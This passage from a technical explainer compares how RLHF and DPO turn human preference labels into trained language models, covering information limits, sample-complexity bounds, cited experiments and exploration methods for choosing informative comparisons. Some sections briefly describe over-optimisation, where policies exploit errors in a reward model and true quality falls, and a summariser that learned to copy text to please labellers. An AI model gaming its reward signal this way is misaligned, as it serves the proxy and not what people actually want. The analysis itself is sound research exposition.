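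These losses are modest, and part of the 1.28 would remain even with perfect knowledge of people's values, because everyone is served the same mixture of coffees. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, the loss disappears when nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to choose it. However, choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a prompt, and the simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real labels may not.

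## How RLHF and DPO turn the same labels into a trained model

RLHF and DPO are designed to produce the same policy when they start from the same preference labels and pretrained model, but in experiments they often produce different ones. The labels limit how much a model can learn about what people want with either method, and the two methods don't come equally close to that limit.

### The limit that the labels set

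In RLHF, what the labels reveal reaches the policy by way of the reward model. Write $r^*$ for the hidden scores, $D$ for the labelled pairs, $r_\phi$ for the fitted reward model, $\pi$ for the trained policy and $M$ for the pretrained models that training starts from. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(r^*; \pi \mid M) \;\le\; I(r^*; r_\phi \mid M) \;\le\; I(r^*; D \mid M)$$

DPO skips the middle step, so it has to satisfy only the outer inequality.

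At 0.36 bit each, 50,000 labels supply at most about 18,000 bits of information about which answers people prefer. Scoring more responses with the reward model doesn't raise this limit.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why most comparisons they cite favour two-stage RLHF over training the policy directly on the labels. They reason that direct training should work at least as well, because a reward model can lose information about preferences but can't create any.

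Part of the answer is that the inequality limits how much information about people a policy can gain, but not how much of that information training uses. The labels may already imply that people would prefer one new response to another, as a maths problem implies its answer, but working that out takes computation. Scoring new responses with a reward model is one way to do it.

### When both methods give the same policy

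Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO can reach the same policy. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy model are equally expressive, so every reward function the reward model can represent corresponds to a policy the policy model can represent. Training must also find the exact optimum at each step, and the policy model must be able to represent it.

Under these conditions, the two methods do the same calculation in a different order, so they make the same mistakes when the labels are few and misleading.

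Swamy and colleagues found that real training doesn't behave this way. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version ran DPO on the human-labelled pairs. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the pair made up of the summaries that the reward model ranked first and last. Both versions used the same loss, settings and number of updates.

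GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the online version's summaries, and the result held across three training runs. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, so offline DPO had left some of the available information unused.

### How large the difference is

The most detailed comparison on ordinary benchmarks is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, with both DPO and RLHF, using the same labelled pairs from five sets of preference data. For RLHF they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores below are averages across several kinds of test, and the model scored 56.8 before preference training.

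| Preference data | DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

RLHF did better with every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. It gained 2.9 points in coding and lost 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more, with a spread of more than six points between the best and worst datasets in the table. With the newer Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO 64.9. (The paper's text describes DPO as the better method for Llama 3, but its results table has these figures.)

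Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Their online and offline versions both used a loss called IPO, which pushes the difference between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. The versions differed only in where the responses came from. A model trained on the human labels labelled the online responses.

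Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence from their starting model, because how far a policy has moved affects its quality. On all four datasets, quality rose with divergence and then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in what they had learned. The online policies were generally better at any given divergence, and their best results were higher. The differences were clear for summarisation and helpfulness but smaller for chat and harmlessness.

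### The policy's own responses and new prompts

Online training has the advantage of covering responses that are missing from the labels. Suppose a dataset contains comparisons between A, B and C, but none with D. The DPO loss depends only on the differences between the log-ratios of A, B and C. If those differences stay the same, so does the loss, whether the policy produces D 3% of the time or 90%. In RLHF, a policy that drifts towards D soon produces it during training, and the reward model scores it. If the reward model generalises correctly from the other responses, its scores will stop the drift.

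The KL penalty, which RLHF applies to responses the policy itself generates, also discourages drift. Swamy and colleagues think this explains only part of the gap between RLHF and DPO, citing experiments in which adding such a penalty to DPO narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations for the difference. Neither the greater variety of the online data nor the lower quality of the offline responses explained it convincingly, and larger policies didn't remove it. Offline training did improve when the responses came from something close to the starting policy, a setup that imitates the first stage of online training.

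RLHF can also use prompts that nobody has labelled. In one experiment, Ivison and colleagues trained a policy on school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K training set, with only a reward model to score its solutions. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. The smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with these prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because its scores were unreliable on unfamiliar problems.

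Adding prompts often doesn't help. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training, the quality of the summaries barely changed. When Ivison and colleagues mixed extra maths and coding prompts into UltraFeedback, the average score fell slightly with each of four reward models. New prompts seem to help when they match a task on which the policy is weak and the reward model is reliable.

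With UltraFeedback labels and prompts, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with the 70-billion-parameter one raised GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%, although both were trained on the same labels. The overall average rose by only 0.6 points. These gains are consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the limit it sets includes the information already in the pretrained models. The larger model has learned more mathematics than the smaller one, and its scores can pass some of that on.

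### What DPO learns from the text of the responses

A preference pair contains two texts as well as a label, and DPO trains on the texts directly. Let $h$ be the gap between the policy's implicit scores for the chosen and rejected responses, $\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)$. One step of training then moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

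The first term in the brackets is the update that supervised fine-tuning would make on the chosen text. The second is the same update for the rejected text, with the sign reversed. The factor in front is largest when the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to rank it correctly.

An answer's text can hold far more information than a preference label. At Thinking Machines Lab's estimate of 1 bit per token, a 300-token answer contains about 300 bits, while the label contains at most 1. If the policy generated both answers, only the label gives it new information. If a stronger model generated them, the text may also contain facts, methods and phrasings that the policy hasn't learned. This information is similar to that in a demonstration, because it shows how the stronger model writes. It reflects what people want only to the extent that they like that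 model's writing.

How much of this reaches the policy depends on the contrast between the two answers. If a strong model wrote both, the update tends to cancel what they share, including facts that both state correctly. If a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a weak one wrote the rejected answer, the update reinforces whatever distinguishes the strong model. When every pair in a dataset has this form, anyone who knows which model wrote each answer can predict all the labels, so the labels give that person no new information. DPO can still improve the policy substantially by training it to write more like the strong model.

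A reward model is trained on the same texts, but it gives the policy only a score. It may learn to reward a correct fact from the strong model's answer, yet the policy benefits only if it happens to write that fact. Tan and colleagues' experiment with planted secrets showed that a policy learns little from rewards for text it never produces. DPO, by contrast, can raise the probability of a text that the policy would almost never have written.

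### Separating the quality of the text from the contrast

Several experiments suggest that the contrast usually matters more than the quality of the texts. UltraFeedback includes an overall score for each response and separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness. When Ivison and colleagues chose the preferred responses by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score, DPO's result rose from 60.3 to 61.0. This gain was as large as the average gain from replacing DPO with PPO. They conclude from this and other comparisons that which response is preferred matters more than how good the responses are.

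In a second version of their summarisation experiment, Swamy and colleagues removed the demonstration-like information. The starting policy wrote all the summaries in the training pairs, and GPT-4o chose the better one in each pair. This time, offline DPO did about as well as a first round of online DPO. The mixture of outside texts in the original dataset had apparently hurt offline DPO more than it had helped. However, GPT-4o also judged the final summaries, so in this version offline DPO was trained directly on the preferences of the model that evaluated it.

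The opposite test strengthens the demonstration part. Ordinary DPO requires the chosen text to become more probable relative to the rejected text, but not in absolute terms. Often both become less probable, and the rejected text's probability falls further. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called DPO-PG that raises the chosen text's probability while lowering the rejected text's probability or keeping it the same.

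Mistral-7B was trained on two instruction datasets, using both DPO-PG and ordinary DPO. With one dataset, DPO-PG scored 24.0% on the chat test Arena-Hard, compared with 25.4% to 30.0% for ordinary DPO at four values of $\beta$. With the other, it scored 19.6%, within ordinary DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4%. DPO-PG did better across eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. Imitating the chosen text more closely may therefore help with factual questions but not with open-ended requests. However, DPO-PG changes the optimisation method as well as the goal, so these results don't isolate the effect of changing the goal.

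Training can correctly lower the probability of a chosen answer. In the running example, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ lowers B from 25% to 24%. B wins most of its comparisons with C and D, but the policy raises A's probability so much that B's falls slightly.

### Preference data as the difference between two policies

Won and colleagues also ask what a preference dataset has to contain for DPO to reach a given target policy $\pi^*$. Their answer is the differential information, the information that would turn the starting model into the target. They represent it as a distribution over responses:

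$$q(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The idea comes from Bayes' rule. If we learn that a response has some property, such as being safe, we update the starting model's probabilities. Responses that are likely to have the property gain probability in proportion to that likelihood, and $q$ measures those gains.

With the hidden scores of the running example and $\beta = 1$, $q$ gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The target policy has the same probabilities because the starting model gave all four answers the same probability. If the starting model instead produced them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, the target would become 43%, 31%, 17% and 9%. $q$ would stay the same because it contains only what the scores add to the starting model.

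Won and colleagues prove that if a dataset's preferences follow $q^\beta$, DPO's log-ratio is the only form of reward, up to a constant, with which preference training recovers the target. They then work out how a developer could build such a dataset without asking anyone to judge the answers. If the chosen responses come from the starting model, the rejected ones should come from

$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

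In the running example with equal starting probabilities, this means drawing the chosen answer evenly from A, B, C and D, and the rejected answer with probabilities of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, respectively. Among the pairs that contain A and B, A is then the chosen answer 73% of the time, the same rate as if people with those hidden scores had labelled them. The labels record only which source each answer came from, but that is all the information DPO needs from them.

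Developers can't use the formula directly, because it requires the target policy, which is what they are trying to find. The theorem also assumes enough data to cover every possible response. It still shows that the right rejected answers depend on how the policy should change next, so "make the rejected answers as bad as possible" and "make them nearly as good as the chosen ones" are both poor general rules.

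Won and colleagues also use $q$ to explain why chosen responses lose probability. For UltraFeedback, they estimate that the distribution the preferences encode has an entropy of 670 to 1,003 bits, compared with 541 for the starting model. Learning this distribution should spread the policy's probability over more responses, taking some from the chosen ones. They argue for this step informally, and one of their entropy estimates in a related experiment was unstable. The entropy figures describe how varied the responses are, not how many bits the policy learned about people.

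### How the error falls with more labels

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive how the error of each method depends on the number of labels. The error is the difference in average true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a separate cost of the KL penalty, it is of order

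$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for RLHF} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled pairs and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features of the prompt and response. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is a weighted sum of $d_P$ known features.

The result assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that there are finitely many prompts and responses, and that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward and policy classes must contain the right answer, and training must find it exactly. The DPO bound also requires a sufficiently large $n$. The hidden constants grow when the labelled pairs cover the features poorly.

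With 1,000 features in both classes and $\beta = 0.1$, 10,000 labels give an error of about 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO. A million labels give about 0.03 for RLHF and 0.01 for DPO. The two formulas give the same error at $d/\beta^2$ labels, which is 100,000 here. Nika and colleagues infer that RLHF does better with few labels and DPO does better with many.

That reading is doubtful when the reward and policy use the same features. For any fixed $\beta$, both methods then give the same policy, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem, so one can't be more accurate than the other. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two need the same number of labels in this setting. The formulas differ because they describe different regimes. If the fitted rewards are wrong by $\varepsilon$, the policy loses at most about $2\varepsilon$,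 and when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\beta$, it loses only about $\varepsilon^2/\beta$. Since $\varepsilon^2$ is roughly $d/n$, $2\varepsilon$ leads to the RLHF formula and $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ to the DPO formula.

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to the starting model, though DPO's formula might also seem to favor one. Nika and colleagues find that the best choice is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes DPO's error $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The remaining difference between the methods is that RLHF's error depends on $d_R$ and DPO's on $d_P$. If a good policy needs ten times as many features as the reward function, DPO needs about ten times as many labels for the same error. The bounds are of little use for large models with more features than labels, because they then exceed 1, the largest error possible.

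### When one of the models is too weak

Most of the theorems so far assume that the models can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues drop this assumption and compare the methods when labels are unlimited.

| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
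| **The policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good as DPO | Either can be better |

In the top right case, RLHF optimises a faulty reward, while DPO doesn't need a reward model. In the bottom left case, no reachable policy fits all the labels. RLHF has the true reward and picks the reachable policy with the highest value, while DPO picks the one that best predicts the labels, which may be a different policy. Online DPO, which collects labels on the policy's own responses, doesn't always solve this. If the reward model and the policy model are both inadequate but equally expressive, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

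Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about faulty reward models. If the best linear reward is off by $\epsilon$, their bound for RLHF includes an extra error of up to $2\epsilon$ that more labels can't remove. DPO's extra error can shrink as the developer lowers $\beta$.

Shi and colleagues reproduced the three unequal cases with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with another model supplying the true rewards. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. With both restrictions, online DPO again did better, probably because the reward model was weaker than the policy. The experiments confirm that the cases can occur but don't show which one describes a modern model.

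### Why DPO may need more labels

Even when the reward model and the policy can both represent the right answer, DPO may have the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy has to give a probability to every token, and the right probability depends on what is likely to follow.

Suppose an answer can begin with "Sure" or "Well". The opening word has no effect on its reward, which is 2 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The starting model continues "Sure" with a good answer 90% of the time and "Well" with a good answer 10% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy raises the odds of "Sure" over "Well" by a factor of

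$$\frac{0.9\,e^2 + 0.1}{0.1\,e^2 + 0.9} \approx 4.1$$

The reward model can ignore the first word, but the policy has to learn this factor, which depends on both the reward and what the starting model tends to write.

Shi and colleagues prove that this can make a large difference when the reward is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of $d$ features affect it. In a task with two-token responses, a reward model can reduce the average squared error in the reward gaps to order $k \log d / n$, whereas DPO can't do better than order $d/n$. DPO can't take advantage of the sparsity because the simple reward turns into a complicated policy.

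The reward model reaches the lower error only with a method that limits the number of features it uses, and this method is slow to compute in general. The paper also analyses a faster method, which has an error guarantee of $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that many labels the faster method's guarantee is worse than $d/n$.

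The advantage may also be modest for real rewards. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a good reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constants, $d$ is then 1.6 to 2.9 times as large as $k \log d$.

In a more direct experiment with ordinary training, they trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety and general quality, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The reward model predicted preferences better when labels were scarce.

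### How well DPO judges unfamiliar responses

A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, and researchers can test how often this reward is higher for the answer people preferred. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model, though their first results suggested the two generalise similarly.

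Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on one dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, which is close to a tie, and in over 90% of those on other datasets. On the other datasets, DPO's implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

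The same pattern appeared when only one thing changed at a time. In one test, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts were the same kind as in training, but a different model had written the responses. Online training involves the second kind of change, because the policy's responses change as it learns.

Swamy and colleagues found that, even on familiar data, an explicit reward model predicted held-out human choices better than a policy trained to serve as a reward model. Adding DPO's comparison with the starting model reduced accuracy further. Lin and colleagues used different tasks and models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but they leave it unclear whether unfamiliar responses cause DPO's disadvantage or only enlarge it.

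In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies picked the preferred answer from a pair more accurately than online policies did, but they wrote worse answers. A policy ranks two texts correctly whenever their log-ratios are in the right order, even if it would hardly ever produce either text.

Accuracy does matter when the implicit reward is used to evaluate new responses for further training. Lin and colleagues gave Gemma-2B, a small Google model, two more rounds of DPO on new prompts, using either reward to evaluate the responses. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

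| Judge of the new responses | After offline DPO | After one more round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Explicit reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

This comparison helps separate two possible causes of RLHF's advantage: fresh responses and a separate reward model. Both rows used new prompts and the policy's own responses, without new human labels. Fresh responses added 1 point with the implicit reward and 3.8 points with the explicit reward model, so most of the gain in this experiment depended on having a separate reward model. The result comes from one small model on one test, and the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

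### Whether checking is easier to learn than generating

Swamy and colleagues propose that a separate reward model helps because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. In their example of a maze, checking that a route reaches the exit without going through a wall is easier than working out which way to turn at every junction. A learner should therefore need fewer labels to learn to judge routes than to learn to find them. Once it can judge routes, it can find good ones by trying them out, which takes computation but no more labels.

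They raise an obvious objection themselves. In their experiments, the reward model and the policy were the same size and equally expressive, so a standard count of the possible solutions gives the reward model no advantage. They reply that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks could represent complicated ones. If so, fitting the reward model first favours simple rewards, and reinforcement learning has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that are not best for any simple reward. They prove that RLHF is equivalent to fitting the labels within the smaller set of policies, provided that the policy model can represent the solution.

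They found some evidence that summaries are easy to judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Ivison and colleagues similarly found that a larger reward model hardly changed the trained policy on most tasks. Maths was the exception, perhaps because judging a solution takes nearly as much skill as writing one.

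The proposal also explains how RLHF can do better than DPO without breaking the data-processing inequality. RLHF benefits from an assumption that people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule. This assumption comes from the way neural networks learn, so it doesn't use up any of the information in the labels. It makes up for labels the developer doesn't have when it is true, but it causes errors when preferences are too complicated for the reward model, and DPO can then be the better choice.

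Swamy and colleagues present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Most of their tests used one task and small models. Nobody has directly measured how simple human preferences are compared with the policies that satisfy them.

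## How many labels are needed, and which comparisons to ask for

The number of labels needed depends on how complicated the goal is and on which responses people compare. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 human comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation. Summarising text took 60,000 labels in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

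### Why 900 comparisons were enough for a backflip

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, each comparison was between two clips of one to two seconds, so the person saw at most an hour of the robot's 70 hours of practice. The reward model scored the rest. The labels therefore only had to convey what a backflip looks like, and the robot learned to do one by trial and error.

A backflip also has a short description. OpenAI published a reward function that produces one without any labels:

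$$\text{backward rotation} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{motor power} + 0.05\,\text{backward slide})$$

Writing down the three coefficients of the backflip reward function takes a few dozen bits, but finding the right measurements takes more. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing the function, and it produced a less elegant backflip than training on comparisons did. The reward learned from comparisons was a neural network and may not have had the same form, so the formula shows only that a simple reward for backflips exists.

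The reward model must also be able to represent the goal. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same kind of robot learned double backflips from 300 human comparisons. The reward model used earlier moments to score the current one, so it could track how many times the robot had turned. A robot trained with a reward model that scored each moment separately didn't learn the double flip.

Other tasks in the 2017 experiments took more labels. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. For seven Atari games, the researchers collected 5,500 human labels per game. The agents improved substantially on most of these games but often fell short of agents trained on the true score. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher score.

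The backflip was a single behaviour, and the researchers themselves supplied the labels and judged the result from video. It shows that a few hundred labels can be enough for a simple goal that a person recognises at a glance. A good summary depends on many more features, and people may not agree about them. In the 2019 experiments, labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the original text because OpenAI had asked them only to ensure accuracy. The models learned to copy, and more labels of the same kind would not have corrected that.

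### How results grow with the number of labels

As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained for long enough exploits errors in its training signal, and its true quality falls even while its score from the reward model keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it limits how much a developer can improve a policy with a given set of labels.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured overoptimization by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. A second reward model, the proxy, was trained on the gold model's preference labels, and the policy was then trained on the proxy's scores. With 90,000 training examples and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, the gold score followed a curve whose shape changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the highest gold score that a proxy of a given size would allow.

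*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers used best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They tried values of $N$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. This peak grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A linear fit in $M$ itself had an $R^2$ of only 0.571.

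On this curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 labels adds about 81% as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but it takes 270,000 extra labels instead of 5,400. A plain $\log M$ curve, on which every tenfold increase adds the same amount, fits almost as well at 0.990. We can't really tell from the data which curve is right, but returns per label fall steeply on both.

A simple calculation gives a similar shape. If response quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $N$ responses is roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. More labels allow a larger $N$ before the proxy's errors start to lower the quality of the chosen response. If that limit on $N$ grows as a power of $M$, peak quality grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Better responses get rarer so quickly that even a much better reward model finds only slightly better ones.

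Adding data other than human labels can help less. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies built on GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on more than 200,000 prompts, which added no new human judgements. The reward rose steadily, but scores on maths and coding tests improved quickly at first and then levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggested that good prompts are scarce.

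More training data for the reward model helped in Hou and colleagues' experiments. They started with 11,000 maths questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question. For the same total number of solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both give 55,000 solutions, but the first set has eight times as many questions. The reward model was trained on whether each solution was correct, so the result may not carry over exactly to human preferences.

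### Asking about the pairs that divide an ensemble

Since extra labels of the usual kind bring so little, researchers have looked for labels that carry more information. The largest gain reported so far is in work from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They compared four algorithms, all based on a reward model:

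| Algorithm | Source of the labelled responses | Which pair gets a label | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | A random pair | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | A random pair | Retrained from scratch at each replacement |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Two of 16 responses, at random | After every 64 labels |
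| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The pair among 16 responses on which an ensemble disagrees most | After every 64 labels |

In all four cases, every label came from a simulator, a reward model trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. The simulator chose between responses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model.

The ensemble in the last algorithm consists of 100 small networks on top of the same language model, which add less than 5% to its parameters. The networks start from different random weights, so they make different predictions until the labels bring them into line. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each network $z$ gives its own probability $p_z$ that the first response wins, and the algorithm asks about the pair

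$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'} \;\mathrm{Var}_z\big[\,p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

This rule avoids pairs that all the networks in the ensemble rate as equally good. If every network predicts a 50% chance that the first option is preferred, the variance is zero. If half the networks predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. The variance is also zero when all the networks predict the same winner with the same probability.

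Asghari and colleagues give examples of the pairs with the highest and lowest variance. In one example, the model had to classify the sentiment of a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers as positive or negative.

| Pair | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | "Positive." | "Positive sentiment." |
| Most informative | "positive" | "Neutral." |

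Choosing between the first two responses reveals at most a preference about wording, while choosing between the other two shows which reading of the comment the labeller accepts. Another prompt was a question about the main reason an article gave for a 1933 order on gold. The two responses in the least informative pair stated the same reason in nearly the same words. Both responses in the most informative pair also gave that reason, but one supported it with historical background and the other with a quotation from the article.

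The researchers picked these examples before training on any labels, when the networks still had random weights. At that stage, the networks' predictions differ most on responses that the language model represents differently, so the examples mainly show that the selection method favors responses that are unlike each other.

### A tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues compared the methods by how often the simulator chose each trained model's responses over the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The same simulator had supplied the training labels, and it followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Real labellers disagree with one another in ways that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

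The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. To obtain it, the researchers fitted this curve to the win rate of each algorithm after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data. The projected gain depends heavily on $b$, which determines how fast the win rate approaches 100%. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the new algorithm's $b$ has to be about 2.2 times that of offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230-fold. The formula for the curve also makes every algorithm's win rate approach 100% eventually, but a 9-billion-parameter model may well stop improving before then.

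The tenfold gain comes from several changes at once. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. The update for a response $y$ compared with $y'$ then pushes the probability of $y$ up or down in proportion to

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

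The pushes for the two responses in a pair would add up to zero without $\epsilon$, which gives each pair a slight net push upwards.

The online algorithms also make better use of the reward model. They train the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, whereas the offline version uses a random pair. Choosing the extremes takes computation but no labels, so some of the gain may come from more thorough optimisation. Without a reward model, the best online method the researchers could build did somewhat better than offline RLHF but fell well short of their online algorithm.

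### Answers that the policy never writes

Even the best choice among 16 responses can't help if none of them is good. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can defeat online DPO, which relies on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses. Their example has a single prompt with two possible answers, and the starting model almost never gives the better one. With a small KL penalty $\beta$, online DPO can fail to find a good policy until the number of rounds exceeds

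$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

At $\beta = 0.01$, this is about 134,000 rounds for a choice between two answers. The labeller would recognise the better answer immediately but never gets to see it. Reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards has the same difficulty when successes are rare.

Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \text{DPO loss}$$

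Here the $\tilde y_i$ are responses that the starting model wrote, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. Training lowers the loss, so the new term makes those responses less probable and leaves more probability for others. This can uncover good responses that training would otherwise have missed. If the other responses are bad, the next labels show this and the DPO loss corrects the policy. Reinforcement learning researchers call this approach optimism because it treats untested options as promising until there is evidence against them.

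Xie and colleagues prove that the number of labels XPO needs depends on how varied the possible policies are, and doesn't grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. If the policies all concentrate on a manageable set of responses, XPO can find good responses even when the starting model rarely writes them. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer preference labels.

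### Why the number of labels can grow exponentially

XPO's error bound still grows exponentially with the reward range, $R_{\max}$, the largest possible difference between the scores of two responses. After $T$ labels, the bound is proportional to $e^{2R_{\max}}/\sqrt{T}$, apart from other factors, so the number of labels needed to guarantee a given accuracy includes a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Xie and colleagues call this exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

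Finding the better of two good answers takes far more labels when people compare each with a much worse answer than when they compare the two directly. Suppose a policy can write two answers with hidden scores of 6 and 7, and the starting model's answer has a score of 0. The first beats the starting model's answer 99.75% of the time, and the second beats it 99.91% of the time. Telling these rates apart by two standard errors takes about 5,500 comparisons for each answer. If people compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. If both good answers scored 3 points higher, the comparisons with the bad answer would have to be 20 times as numerous, while the number of direct comparisons needed would stay the same.

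Careless mistakes make indirect comparisons even less useful. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, however large the gap. Under that assumption, the direct comparison takes about 19 labels instead of 15. The indirect one takes nearly 200,000 for each answer, because random mistakes make the small difference between the two win rates much harder to detect.

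Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this observation to remove the exponential growth. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps replacing the answers that serve as the point of comparison:

1. The starting model serves as the first comparison policy.
2. The policy in training and the comparison policy each write a response to a prompt, and a labeller chooses between them.
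3. A modified DPO loss trains the policy on these labels and rewards it for exploring responses that might beat the comparison policy.
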